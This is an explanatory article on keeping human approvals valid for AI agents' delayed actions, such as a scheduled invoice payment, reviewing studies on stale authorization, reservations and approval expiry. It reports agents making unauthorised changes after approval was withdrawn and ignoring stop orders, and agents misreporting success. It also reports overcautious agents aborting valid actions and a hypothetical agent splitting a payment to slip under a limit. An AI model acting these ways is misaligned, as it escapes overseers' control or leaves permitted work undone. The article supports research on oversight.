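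If the software inserted the new account number and paid straight away, it would be making a different payment from the one the manager approved, so the binding would fail. It would also break the terms the user set on Monday, which allow payment only to the bank details on Monday's invoice. The new number may be genuine, or it may have come from someone posing as the supplier, and a person should find out which.

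If the software compared the account number instead of the version, it would not refuse actions because of harmless edits to the record. The company could also have the software reread the record whenever an approver opens a request. The manager would then have seen the new number at 08:30 and avoided a wasted approval, but the software would still need to check again at the commit.

As things stand, the software has to send the manager a new request showing both account numbers. The user also has to agree to the new account before anyone can pay into it.

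## Keeping a pending approval valid, or letting it expire

The payment could also have failed even if nobody had touched the supplier's bank record. Suppose the record stays at version 7, but the money comes from a monthly budget of 20,000 euros that several agents share. At 02:00 on Friday, the company has spent 15,000 euros of that budget, so the agent's 4,000-euro payment fits. At 07:15, another run asks to pay a different supplier 2,000 euros, which needs no approval because it is below the 3,000-euro limit. If that payment goes through, the payment the manager approves at 08:30 would bring the total to 21,000 euros.

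A system can handle the wait in three ways:

- It can re-check at the end, let other work go ahead in the meantime, and refuse the waiting action if it no longer fits.
- It can make a reservation, which sets aside what the action needs so that nothing else can use it.
- It can let the approval expire after a certain time, whether or not anything has changed.

A company can combine them, for example by giving a reservation an expiry time.

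### Who gets the money

The choice determines which supplier gets paid on Friday morning:

| Method | At 07:15, the 2,000-euro payment | At 08:30, the approved 4,000-euro payment | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check after approval | Goes through | Goes through | 21,000 euros, over budget |
| Re-check at the end | Goes through | The software refuses it | 17,000 euros |
| Lock the whole budget during the wait | Waits, and the software refuses it after 08:30 | Goes through | 19,000 euros |
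| Reserve 4,000 euros at 02:03 | The software refuses it, because only 1,000 euros are free | Goes through | 19,000 euros |

Re-checking alone favours the payment that finishes first. Payments that need a person's approval nearly always take longer than those that don't, so the ones the company considers important enough to review tend to lose out to small automatic ones, and the manager's work on them is wasted. A reservation instead favours the payment that was requested first.

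A reservation has the opposite weakness, because the software refuses the 2,000-euro payment to hold money for one that the manager may reject. If the manager says no at 08:30, the 4,000 euros return to the budget, but somebody has to request the smaller payment again. Locking the whole budget avoids this, because the smaller payment waits and can go ahead after a rejection. But a lock would also delay a 900-euro payment that the budget can cover whatever the manager decides, while a reservation would let it through.

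### Why two correct checks can break a limit

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, illustrate the problem with a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. Each check reads a total of 9 and correctly allows its transfer. Both transfers then go through, bringing the team's total to 11.

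An ordinary database may not detect a conflict here, because the transfers change different accounts and overlap only in the team's total, which the spending rule depends on. Peng and Wu call this failure stale authorization. A stale approval is the same failure, with a person's decision coming between the check and the action.

They define a correct outcome as one that meets a condition called policy-state serializability. Even if the actions overlapped, it must be possible to put them in an order, one at a time, where each decision is the one the rules would have given at that point. Running the actions in that order must produce the same effects and final state as the actual run. If one action finished before another began, it must also come first in the order.

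In symbols, let Sᵢ be the facts that the rules depend on, such as the total spent, just before action *i*. The decision on a request reqᵢ is

dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))

where Qᵢ looks up the necessary facts and Pᵢ is the policy. If dᵢ is "allow", the effect Eᵢ changes the state to Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ). If dᵢ is "deny", the state stays as it was.

Whichever of the two transfers comes first raises the total to 10, so the rules must deny the other. Because neither order permits both transfers, a total of 11 violates the condition.

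In the invoice example, re-checking and reserving both satisfy it. Re-checking puts the 2,000-euro payment first in the list, so the 4,000-euro payment no longer fits. Reserving puts the 4,000-euro payment first. That order is legitimate because the larger payment had begun earlier and was still unfinished when the software refused the smaller one at 07:15.

So the condition prevents overspending, but it does not determine who should get the money or guarantee that an approved action will ever happen. An action waiting for a person has no place in the list until the system finally allows or denies it.

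### Taking turns on a shared limit

Peng and Wu built a program called MasuGate to enforce the condition. Each rule lists the facts it reads, and each action lists the facts it reads and changes, using shared names such as `team-budget:research`. If one action changes a fact that the rule for another action reads, MasuGate processes the two actions one at a time. Actions with no facts in common can proceed at the same time.

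MasuGate can also reserve part of a budget. Creating a reservation removes the amount from the available budget in a single step. Using the reservation spends the amount at most once, and cancelling it returns the amount.

In the main race test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A program that checked the total before paying let through 79.4 transfers on average. Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through an average of 80.8 when the calling program supplied the total. In their worst runs, the two allowed 30 and 31 stale transfers, respectively. MasuGate allowed 50 and refused 206, with or without reservations.

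Any engine would give the same answers as Cedar if another program gave it a figure that could change before the payment, so the fault was not in Cedar's rules. Two older methods, a single lock around all payments and a database transaction with the spending rule written into its code, got the same perfect result as MasuGate, so the test also does not show that a company needs MasuGate.

MasuGate's advantages over those methods are practical. When each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of protected work, the single lock completed 52.7 transfers a second, because transfers from unrelated budgets had to wait for each other. MasuGate completed 86.4 without reservations and about 64 with them. Without the protected work, the single lock was slightly faster. The hand-written transaction was about as fast as MasuGate but harder to change. Five rule changes required editing 22 lines of trusted payment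 code in the hand-written version and 4 in MasuGate, where most of the changes went into a separate policy file.

Overspending of this kind also happens outside experiments. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents spent more than their operators intended, mostly on calls to language models. The largest loss was about $2,150. In 11 of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue, which includes missing features as well as incidents, several subagents drew on one budget. When Khan reproduced that situation without coordination, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that coordinated access, including one with an ordinary lock, never exceeded it. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are.

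### What happened during a simulated approval

The race test involved no waiting. In a further test, Peng and Wu had one transfer wait a second for a simulated approval. Meanwhile, 16 transfers tried to use other budgets, and one competitor wanted the same budget:

| Method | Waiting transfer | Unrelated transfers | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | Goes through | None finish during the wait | Waits |
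| Re-check at the end | Loses its approval | All finish during the wait | Goes through |
| Lock only the affected budget | Goes through | All finish during the wait | Waits about a second, then gets a refusal |
| Reserve the amount | Goes through | All finish during the wait | Gets a refusal at once |

They then ran 64 clients across up to 64 teams, with a tenth of the transfers needing approval. Re-checking invalidated every pending approval, while locks and reservations preserved every one. The test deliberately set competitors against the waiting transfers, so companies should not expect to lose every approval. The result does show that re-checking can make human approval useless even when it prevents every overspend.

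Preserving the approvals slowed other work. With two, four or eight teams, all unrelated transfers finished within the second under every method except locking everything. With 16 teams, 75.0% finished when MasuGate re-checked, 56.2% when it reserved and 39.1% when it locked the affected budgets. With 64 teams, the figures were 18.0%, 12.4% and 7.5%. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown under locks and reservations to queues in their prototype and its database. Re-checking also slowed, so reservations can account for only part of the slowdown.

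Such delays hardly matter for a payment that waits overnight. *Continuum* and similar systems for serving agents handle pauses of seconds, but *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) notes that human approvals can take minutes to hours. The bigger problem with a long wait is that nobody else can use the reserved money, which a one-second test cannot measure.

A more realistic comparison used a simulated purchasing department, though it was scripted and involved no language model. In each run, 256 purchases competed for team budgets, stock and a daily allowance for running agents. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 valid purchases with either reservations or re-checking. But with reservations, an average of 13.8 purchases that needed human review reached approval and kept it, compared with 4.4 under re-checking.

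Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, tested on the same purchases, completed 71.6, of which only 59.0 were valid. Its built-in cost guard fully protected the daily allowance. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before the purchase and did not protect them afterwards, so one team and one item went over their limits in every run.

### What a reservation ties up

The software could reserve the 4,000 euros when the agent proposes the payment at 02:03, or much earlier. Dakota, the payments company, deducts each scheduled payment in advance from the agent's budget for the period in which it will be paid. Under this scheme, the software would have reserved the money for the invoice on Monday. The company paying the invoice would know earlier how much it can still spend, but it could not use the reserved money for anything else for four days.

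Dakota also reports separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole. A program that reads only the payee's limit could schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit.

Card payments routinely use reservations that expire. A hotel can reserve the price of a stay before a guest arrives and collect it at check-out. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, most online card reservations last seven days, but those for Visa payments that the merchant starts last 4 days and 18 hours. If the merchant collects only part of the reserved amount, the rest usually becomes available again. If it collects nothing in time, Stripe cancels the payment and the whole amount becomes available. Stripe does not offer reservations for some payment methods, including ACH, the American system for bank-to-bank payments, so a company that pays suppliers through their bank accounts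 may have to reserve the money in its own books.

The invoice states the exact sum to reserve. The cost of a language model's answer is harder to know in advance because it depends on how much text the model produces. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so the software could refuse work that would have fitted the budget. A more exact count brought the reservation close to the actual cost but took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

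The software also has to decide when to release the money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which reserves nothing, from a durable reservation. The system releases a reservation if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it charges the full reserved amount. Suppose the connection to the bank fails just after the company sends the payment order. The 4,000 euros should stay reserved until someone finds out whether the bank paid. Releasing them sooner would let the 2,000-euro payment through and could take the company over budget.

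Unanswered requests can use up a budget without anyone spending money. If a weekly run requests payment of the same 4,000-euro invoice twice, the two reservations would block 8,000 euros. A misled agent could also block the budget by proposing payments that no manager would approve. The company would need to limit how much pending requests can reserve, as well as how much agents can spend.

### What a reservation should not protect

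A reservation stops others from spending the money set aside for a payment, but the payment should still be subject to rule changes. If the company cuts the budget to 18,000 euros at 07:00, the software should refuse the payment at 08:30 even though the money is set aside, since 15,000 plus 4,000 exceeds the new budget.

Changes to a budget also have to preserve the record of past spending. Dakota's customers previously had to cancel a spending mandate and create another to change it. According to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, this silently gave the agent a fresh budget, because the new mandate started with no spending recorded. Dakota now offers early access to amended mandates that keep the current period's spending record. In the invoice example, any change to the budget should carry over both the 15,000 euros already spent and the 4,000 euros reserved.

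Reserving works well for money, because a system can divide it and return what it does not use, but not for a bank record. If the company locked the supplier's record until 08:30, the manager's approval would stay valid, but a colleague could not enter the correct account number. For facts like this, the software should allow the change and re-check before the payment.

### Reserving permission between two services

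When approvals and supplier records belong to separate services, Santos-Grueiro's reservations set aside permission instead of money. For the invoice, the process would be:

1. After the manager approves, the approval service confirms that the approval still stands and issues a reservation. It names the approval, the exact payment, the policy version, the version of the supplier record, an expiry time and a number that the system can use only once.
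2. The service that holds the supplier record compares these details with the payment request and the current record, and checks that the reservation has not expired.
3. In one indivisible step, it marks the number as used and releases the payment.

A program cannot use the reservation for a different payee, and a retry fails because the number has already been used. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar one-use approval. In its example, someone approves the payment of invoice 4711, and the company then blocks the vendor. The old approval no longer permits the payment because it was tied to the earlier state.

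In Santos-Grueiro's design, however, withdrawing an approval does not cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. In one test, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The approver withdrew approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until the end of tick 12, and the system refused it at tick 13.

The expiry time therefore limits how long the system can act on a withdrawn approval. If the reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. For a one-minute reservation and clocks accurate to within a second, that is 62 seconds. Santos-Grueiro says that if a withdrawal must take effect immediately, the services need revocable reservations or must coordinate the final step.

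Cancelling an agent's password or token may not help either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an action can be prepared using a token and then committed without the token being checked again. To stop the payment, the company also has to cancel the prepared order.

### Short windows and crowded targets

A short reservation limits the damage from a late withdrawal, but it can expire before the software uses it. Santos-Grueiro tested this with groups of 16 workers, each making a change to a different target. On a desktop computer, almost none of the 1,600 attempts finished when the reservation lasted 100 milliseconds. About 98.6% finished when it lasted one second, and all finished when it lasted ten seconds.

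Much of the delay came from the test program that ran the workers, which took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. This fell to about 21 milliseconds when each worker had its own process on cloud machines. In that setup, at least 95.5% of attempts finished with a 100-millisecond window, and nearly all did with a 300-millisecond window. A company should measure the delay in its own software before choosing a window. For a single payment, a few seconds would probably be plenty.

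Longer windows did not help when all 16 workers tried to change the same target. Each reservation named the target's current version, and the first successful change created a new version, which made the other 15 reservations useless. The success rate was 1 in 16, or 6.25%, with both one-second and ten-second windows. With four workers, it was 25%. On the cloud machines, exactly one worker in each group of 16 succeeded, even with 100-millisecond windows.

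This is the correct result if any change to the target makes the other requests unsafe, but it would be a poor way to manage a budget. Sixteen payments of 1,000 euros fit into an unused budget of 20,000 euros. If each reservation recorded the version of the budget record, the first payment would cause the other 15 to fail. Reserving amounts instead, as MasuGate does, would let all 16 through.

Neither study tested reservations under conditions close to those in a company. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with real services, every withdrawal came before the reservation. Only the tests with a simulated clock included a withdrawal while a reservation was active. Neither study tested long periods of heavy use or a failure of the approval service. Peng and Wu left payments and other actions outside the company's database to future work.

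### How long an approval should last

A common approach sets a fixed lifetime based on risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets a permission's maximum lifetime at L/w, where L is a constant and w is higher for riskier permissions. With L set to 60 minutes, a read permission can last up to 60 minutes and a write permission up to 20. The issuing service withdraws the permission, so the agent does not have to cooperate.

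If the invoice payment got a 20-minute permission at 02:03, it would lapse at 02:23, more than six hours before the manager arrived. AP2's advice to use the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish has to allow for the time a person takes to answer. It would be better to give each part of the process its own lifetime:

| What expires | When it starts | Sensible end for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
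| The request to the manager | 02:03 | 18:00, when the user's permission ends |
| The reserved 4,000 euros | 02:03 | 18:00, or earlier if the manager refuses |
| The manager's approval | 08:30 | 09:00, or just after noon if the company pays in a batch then |
| The permission reserved between the two services | Just before the payment | A few seconds later |

An approval can also expire after a set number of uses. Zhang and Zhang limit their permissions by the number of protected actions instead of by a deadline, though they note that a company could use both. One use is an obvious limit for an invoice, but the approval also needs a deadline, or it would still be valid next month if unused.

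Neither limit depends on what the approval was for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token can remain valid after the task is complete, or expire halfway through. Very short lifetimes also lead to more requests, which can tire people and encourage them to grant broad permissions such as "remember my approval".

### Estimating a lifetime from the rate of change

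Shraga and colleagues propose setting the lifetime according to how close an approval is to becoming invalid and how quickly the relevant value has been changing. Their simulated systems approve an action only if some measured value, such as the share of lost messages in a sensor network, is on the right side of a threshold. They estimate how many steps the approval will remain valid:

horizon = min(cap, safety margin ÷ recent volatility)

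The safety margin is the distance between the value and the threshold. Volatility is a running average of the size of recent changes, in which the latest change counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. The cap prevents very long lifetimes, and a minimum volatility prevents division by zero when the value has not moved.

Suppose an action is allowed only while message loss is at most 0.10. The current value is 0.06, so the margin is 0.04. If recent changes average 0.01 per step, the approval should last 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4 steps. The system would allow the action after a four-step delay but would use a predetermined fallback after an eight-step delay.

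The estimate would be a guarantee if the value could never move by more than 0.01 in a step, but the average does not rule out a larger jump. A single jump of 0.05 would take the value to 0.11 and invalidate the approval after one step, but would raise the average only to 0.014. The formula also ignores direction, so a value moving quickly away from the threshold shortens the estimated lifetime too.

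Shraga and colleagues compared the rule with a system that used every approval, after a delay of eight steps. The table shows how many of the approvals that passed were no longer valid:

| Simulated system | No lifetime | With the estimated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Simulator for cloud resources | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
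| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

These figures count only actions that the rule let through, so a rule that blocked nearly everything, including good actions, could also score close to 0%. The paper does not give the number of blocked actions. It reports average reward, a score of how well the system did its job (higher is better), only for the sensor network.

The average reward was −960 when the system used every approval, and applying the estimated lifetime did not reduce it. A version that considered only the safety margin also let no expired approvals through, but its reward fell to −1,050. A fixed maximum age for all approvals gave a reward of −1,200. In this system, at least, the fixed limit blocked useful actions that the estimate allowed. The other four have no such comparison, and the result also depends on what the system does when it rejects an action.

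These control systems are simulated, and the results are not direct evidence about human approvals. In a separate test, four language models replaced the fixed rule as approvers for the sensor network, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were not allowed eight steps later. Some of those approvals may have been wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues did not test the estimated lifetime on the models' approvals.

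The method's rule for measuring an approval's age does apply to people. The age is counted from when the system collected the information, not from when the decision was made. The system collected the information at 02:03, so the manager's approval is almost six and a half hours old at 08:31.

The formula suits the invoice less well. After the 4,000-euro payment, the budget would have 1,000 euros left. If other payments had averaged 100 euros an hour, the formula would keep the approval valid for ten hours, until about noon, but the 2,000-euro payment at 07:15 would invalidate it by itself. A budget that changes in large, irregular steps needs a reservation or a check at the commit, whatever expiry time the company chooses.

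## What agents do when permission changes before they act

At 08:31 the payment software blocked the payment because its own check found that the supplier's bank record had changed. Such checks take work to build, so a company might prefer to instruct the agent to pay only if the approval is still valid and the facts behind it haven't changed. A capable model can understand that rule, but to follow it, the model also has to notice when something has changed.

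### A rule in the prompt

Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it to a service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, usually just after the agent had prepared the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on, such as the version of a record. Each task had two such alterations, which gives 36 runs per model for each of three set-ups:

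- Silence: the agent received no signal.
- Notice: a factual notice of the alteration arrived with the result of the agent's preparation.
- Status tool: the agent received no notice but could look up the current status at any time.

The service did not check permission in these runs, so only the agent could prevent an unauthorised change. The table shows how many runs completed the task with one:

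| Model | Silence | Notice | Status tool | Runs that looked up the status after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

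Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. The API refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's results cover a different mix of tasks and are hard to compare with the rest. Refusals were about as common when nothing had changed, so they don't indicate that Fable had detected a withdrawn approval.

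Without a signal that permission had changed, every model made an unauthorised change in most of its runs. The models were able to do the tasks. When nothing changed, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs, and Fable completed all 46 that its provider answered.

### What the agents could have found out

In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the agent's right to continue, and none of the agent's tools could reveal it. Completing the task in those runs was unauthorised however carefully the agent worked, but it would be unfair to blame the model for missing a change it had no way to detect.

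In the other 14, the agent could have found the change in permission with the tools it already had, for example by reading the record again. All five models missed it more often than not and completed the task with an unauthorised change. Gemma did so in 13 of the 14, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9, GPT in 8, and Fable in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

The supplier's new account number is a discoverable change because the agent could reread the bank record before proposing the payment. If a manager withdraws approval, that change is hidden unless the approval system lets the agent look it up.

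A status look-up tool helps only if the agent uses it at the right time. GPT used the tool after the change in nearly every run, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and improved much less. Developers who provide this tool should probably tell the agent to use it immediately before the write, although the study did not test that instruction separately.

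Sometimes an agent never receives the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 risky tasks that depended on facts about the organisation the models could not see. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of these tasks. The models also made mistakes in 2 to 8 of 60 harmless tasks, so they were not simply too willing to act. Even a more capable model would need to be given the missing facts.

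### Notices

Giving agents a notice worked much better than giving them none. GPT made one unauthorised completion in 36 runs, and Sonnet and Fable made none. Qwen still made 15, but in 12 of those it had sent the write together with the preparation, before a notice could reach it.

To separate the effect of the notice from chance, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice arrived before any write. Unauthorised completions fell from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34 pairs, from 17 to none in GPT's 20, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32, and from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22.

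An agent may also continue after reading a notice to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine check of a server's health, then told them to stop once they had run one or two commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished the check in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared at the end of a command's output, and they acknowledged it every time but continued when it appeared as a message in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the order in the command output.

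These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. In Santos-Grueiro's study, GPT, Fable and Sonnet followed notices that arrived with a tool's result. A company should still test whether its own agent stops, because an agent that mentions a notice in its report may have ignored it while working.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate study of 54 tasks, Santos-Grueiro showed models the result of a validity check and had them either commit or abort the action, with no chance to check again. Sonnet and Gemma committed none of the 215 actions marked invalid, and GPT committed four. But of the 54 valid actions, Sonnet aborted 32, Gemma 29 and GPT all 54. GPT's stated reason was that the action needed another check. Qwen, by contrast, committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

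An overcautious agent would leave the supplier unpaid. If the company warns its agent about possible changes, it should also give the agent a way to check whether anything has changed.

### Full marks for an unauthorised change

Ordinary tests of agents can miss all of this. τ-bench, a widely used test, has agents handle requests from a simulated shop's customers, then compares the shop's final database with the correct result. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a permission to act on the customer's account. The permission's owner could revoke it, and it was kept outside the shop's database.

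When the owner revoked permission just before the agent's first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each still completed all three tasks. The official scorer gave full credit to all 12 runs, and to the one run that Qwen completed after the same kind of revocation. When the first four models learned of the revocation by looking up the status, they made no changes and scored zero. A developer who chose a model by this score would favour agents that missed the revocation.

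The scorer worked as intended, since the database was correct. The same problem can arise without a revocation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks on airline tasks but a judge model reported broken procedures. A closer analysis confirmed violations in 30 of those runs, including cases where the agent offered compensation the airline's policy did not permit.

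Success scores catch some violations. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that cancelling an ineligible airline booking leaves the database in the wrong state, so the scorer counts it as a failure. Blocking such actions improved the agents' scores because the agents could then try something else. A score based on the final state can test rules about what the result should be, but it cannot test who allowed a change or whether that permission still held. For example, a test that checks only for a 4,000-euro payment to the supplier would pass with or without the manager's approval.

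Agents' own reports are no substitute for checking. In *EnvOS* (2026), agents that operate a computer confidently reported success on tasks they had failed after an unannounced change.

Counting only the actions a system blocks has the opposite flaw, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore score a forbidden action and a required, permitted action as a pair:

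C = (1 − D)A

D is 1 if the forbidden action happens, and A is 1 if the permitted action happens. Otherwise, each is 0. C is 1 only if D = 0 and A = 1. An agent that pays every invoice has D = 1, and an agent that pays none has A = 0, so C is 0 for both.

One filter in the experiments recognised sensitive data by type and withheld the forbidden item in about 88% of runs. But it never got a pair right, because it could not tell that item from a similar one the task needed.

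### Stop, ask again or plan afresh

What an agent should do after a refusal depends on what has changed. Santos-Grueiro repeated the service tasks with a service that refused unauthorised changes, which gave 108 runs per model. In 66 of them, the owner had withdrawn permission without offering a replacement, so the correct response was to stop. In the other 42, the agent could still finish the task legitimately by getting up-to-date facts, completing a missing step or correcting its request.

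GPT finished 30 of those 42, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. Fable's provider refused the other 13 runs, so Fable finished every one it could attempt. Sonnet had respected every notice but left more than half of the recoverable tasks unfinished, so an agent that stops when it should may still be poor at finding a permitted way to continue.

A set of coding tasks shows how instructions can help. Agents using OpenHands fixed bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then had to publish the result to production, the version people use. The instructions named a command for checking the approval's status. They also told the agents to publish to staging, a separately approved trial version, if they lost approval for production.

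The owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet all tried to publish to production without first checking the approval's current status, and the service rejected the attempts. They then published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. When the service did not check the approval, the same three models published to production in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so a developer looking only at the test results would have seen nothing wrong.

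Qwen and Gemma published nothing in 30 of 32 runs, mostly because they hit the step limit. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

Staging was a good fallback because somebody had approved it separately and the instructions named it. An agent that invents its own fallback may defeat the purpose of the refusal. For example, an agent told that 4,000 euros is above the limit could propose two payments of 2,000 euros. Monday's permission prevents this by allowing only one payment.

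The wording of a refusal also affects what agents do next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, most of them small, on customer-service tasks, comparing a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and hinted at the missing step. The fuller message reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that the agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share should not approach 100%, because many of the remaining actions should never have gone ahead.

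Hints can also backfire. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of a refusal strongly affects whether an agent respects it. For the invoice, the message could say that the supplier's account has changed since the approval and that the manager must review the payment again. It should not encourage the agent to complete the payment some other way.

### Reading the policy again

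An agent that plans afresh also needs the current rules. Zhang and colleagues tested teams of two, four or eight agents working under a policy that reversed during the task. In half of the cases, a permitted action became forbidden, and in the other half, a forbidden action became permitted. They ran 240 evaluations of each method, of which 120 had an action that the new policy allowed:

| Method | Actions that broke the new policy | Permitted actions completed |
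|---|---|---|
| Keep using the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then check the version before acting | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Using the old policy gave the wrong result every time, whether the change had granted or removed permission. Rereading the policy fixed all but one case. Adding a version check stopped the remaining violation but also blocked 37 permitted actions. The check accepted a proposal only if it could link the action to the right records, which it could do for 170 of the 240 proposals.

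Blocking 37 good actions to stop one bad one may be worthwhile for large payments, where a mistaken refusal takes up a few minutes of a manager's time. It would not be worthwhile for nightly summaries. The company could also have ordinary software fill in the record identifiers and version numbers, so that a model's clerical errors do not block a permitted payment.

In a second experiment, agents submitted a proposal based on the old policy, and the check refused it. Some agents then got a message explaining the mismatch and one chance to correct the proposal. They completed none of the 120 permitted actions, while agents that read the current policy before drafting completed all 120. More chances or a better message might have helped, but the result suggests that an agent should start again from the current rules and facts instead of correcting its old request.

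Some newer models reread the record on their own after a change is refused. When an added check refused outdated ticket changes in Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet reread the ticket first in all 20 runs. They then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones. In the invoice example, the agent should likewise reread the bank record after 08:31 before it prepares a new request.

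### Finishing what a person approved

An agent can also fail by leaving approved work undone. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 retail cases twice each from the same starting data, once with the customer approving an action and once with the customer rejecting it. The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

None of the models carried out a rejected action in 300 runs, and they completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In one of the seven unfinished cases, GPT-6.1-Sol reasonably stopped to tell the customer about a price difference. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second one that the customer had already approved. During an unattended run, an unnecessary question like that could delay the work until morning.

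Deng and colleagues then tried different ways of presenting the approval in 3,300 more runs, 68 of which remained unfinished. The most consistent was a ledger that listed what the customer had approved and what the agent had already done. With it, each model finished all 150 of its runs. Restating the exact approved action raised GPT-6.1-Sol from 142 to 150 of 150 on the same tasks, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still missed six. Only a few tasks account for these differences, so the ledger's advantage could be due to chance. A ledger is easy to keep, though, and would be useful for a run that pays several suppliers.

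The software around the models dropped far more approved actions than the models did. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after restoring paused runs because it had saved the approvals but lost track of the work still to be done. With its code repaired, it carried out all 672. Google's Agent Development Kit dropped one of two approved cancellations in every test where both approvals arrived in a single reply.

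Deng and colleagues replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and found that 4 of 59 carried out the action after the person chose "Reject". Three never checked the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the record. These faults show that developers need to test both approval and rejection, and to check what happened to the order or payment as well as what the screen shows. The cases and workflows were not a random sample, so these rates do not show how often such faults occur in practice.

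### Why instructions are not enough

Good instructions can still prevent a lot of wasted work, such as sending the manager requests that are bound to fail. For the invoice, the company should tell the agent to reread the bank record and the payment limit just before proposing a payment, and to start again from current facts after a refusal. The company should also notify the agent of relevant changes during the run.

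But instructions work only if the model still has a turn to follow them. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used part of the money. All 12 approved transfers still went through, four for each model. In 12 other runs, the person withdrew an approved transfer and asked for a different one. Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message, so the model could not have prevented it.

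Even when the model has a turn, a request to stop may fail. Munirathinam compared such requests with software that ends the agent's loop as soon as an order to stop appears. The software stopped all 120 runs, as its design guarantees, while the requests stopped 28 of 120. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

At 08:31 on Friday, the agent has no more turns in which to act, so only the payment software's check can stop the money from going to the old account, however well the company has instructed the agent.

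## How well people review delayed actions

The payment software refused the payment at 08:31 because the supplier's bank record had a new version number, a change any program can detect. The manager's job was to catch problems a program can't, such as an invoice for goods nobody ordered. No published study seems to have tested approvals in scheduled runs, so it is hard to say how reliably people catch such problems hours after the request. The closest evidence comes from people who approve an agent's actions while it works, programmers who review agents' code hours later, and pilots.

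### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates alone are weak evidence of whether people read the prompts, since most requests are harmless. Testing that requires showing people a prompt they should refuse.

Anthropic paid a research vendor to test whether people reviewing permission prompts would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 professional testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them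 careless, and Anthropic was using the result to promote its own alternative to prompts.

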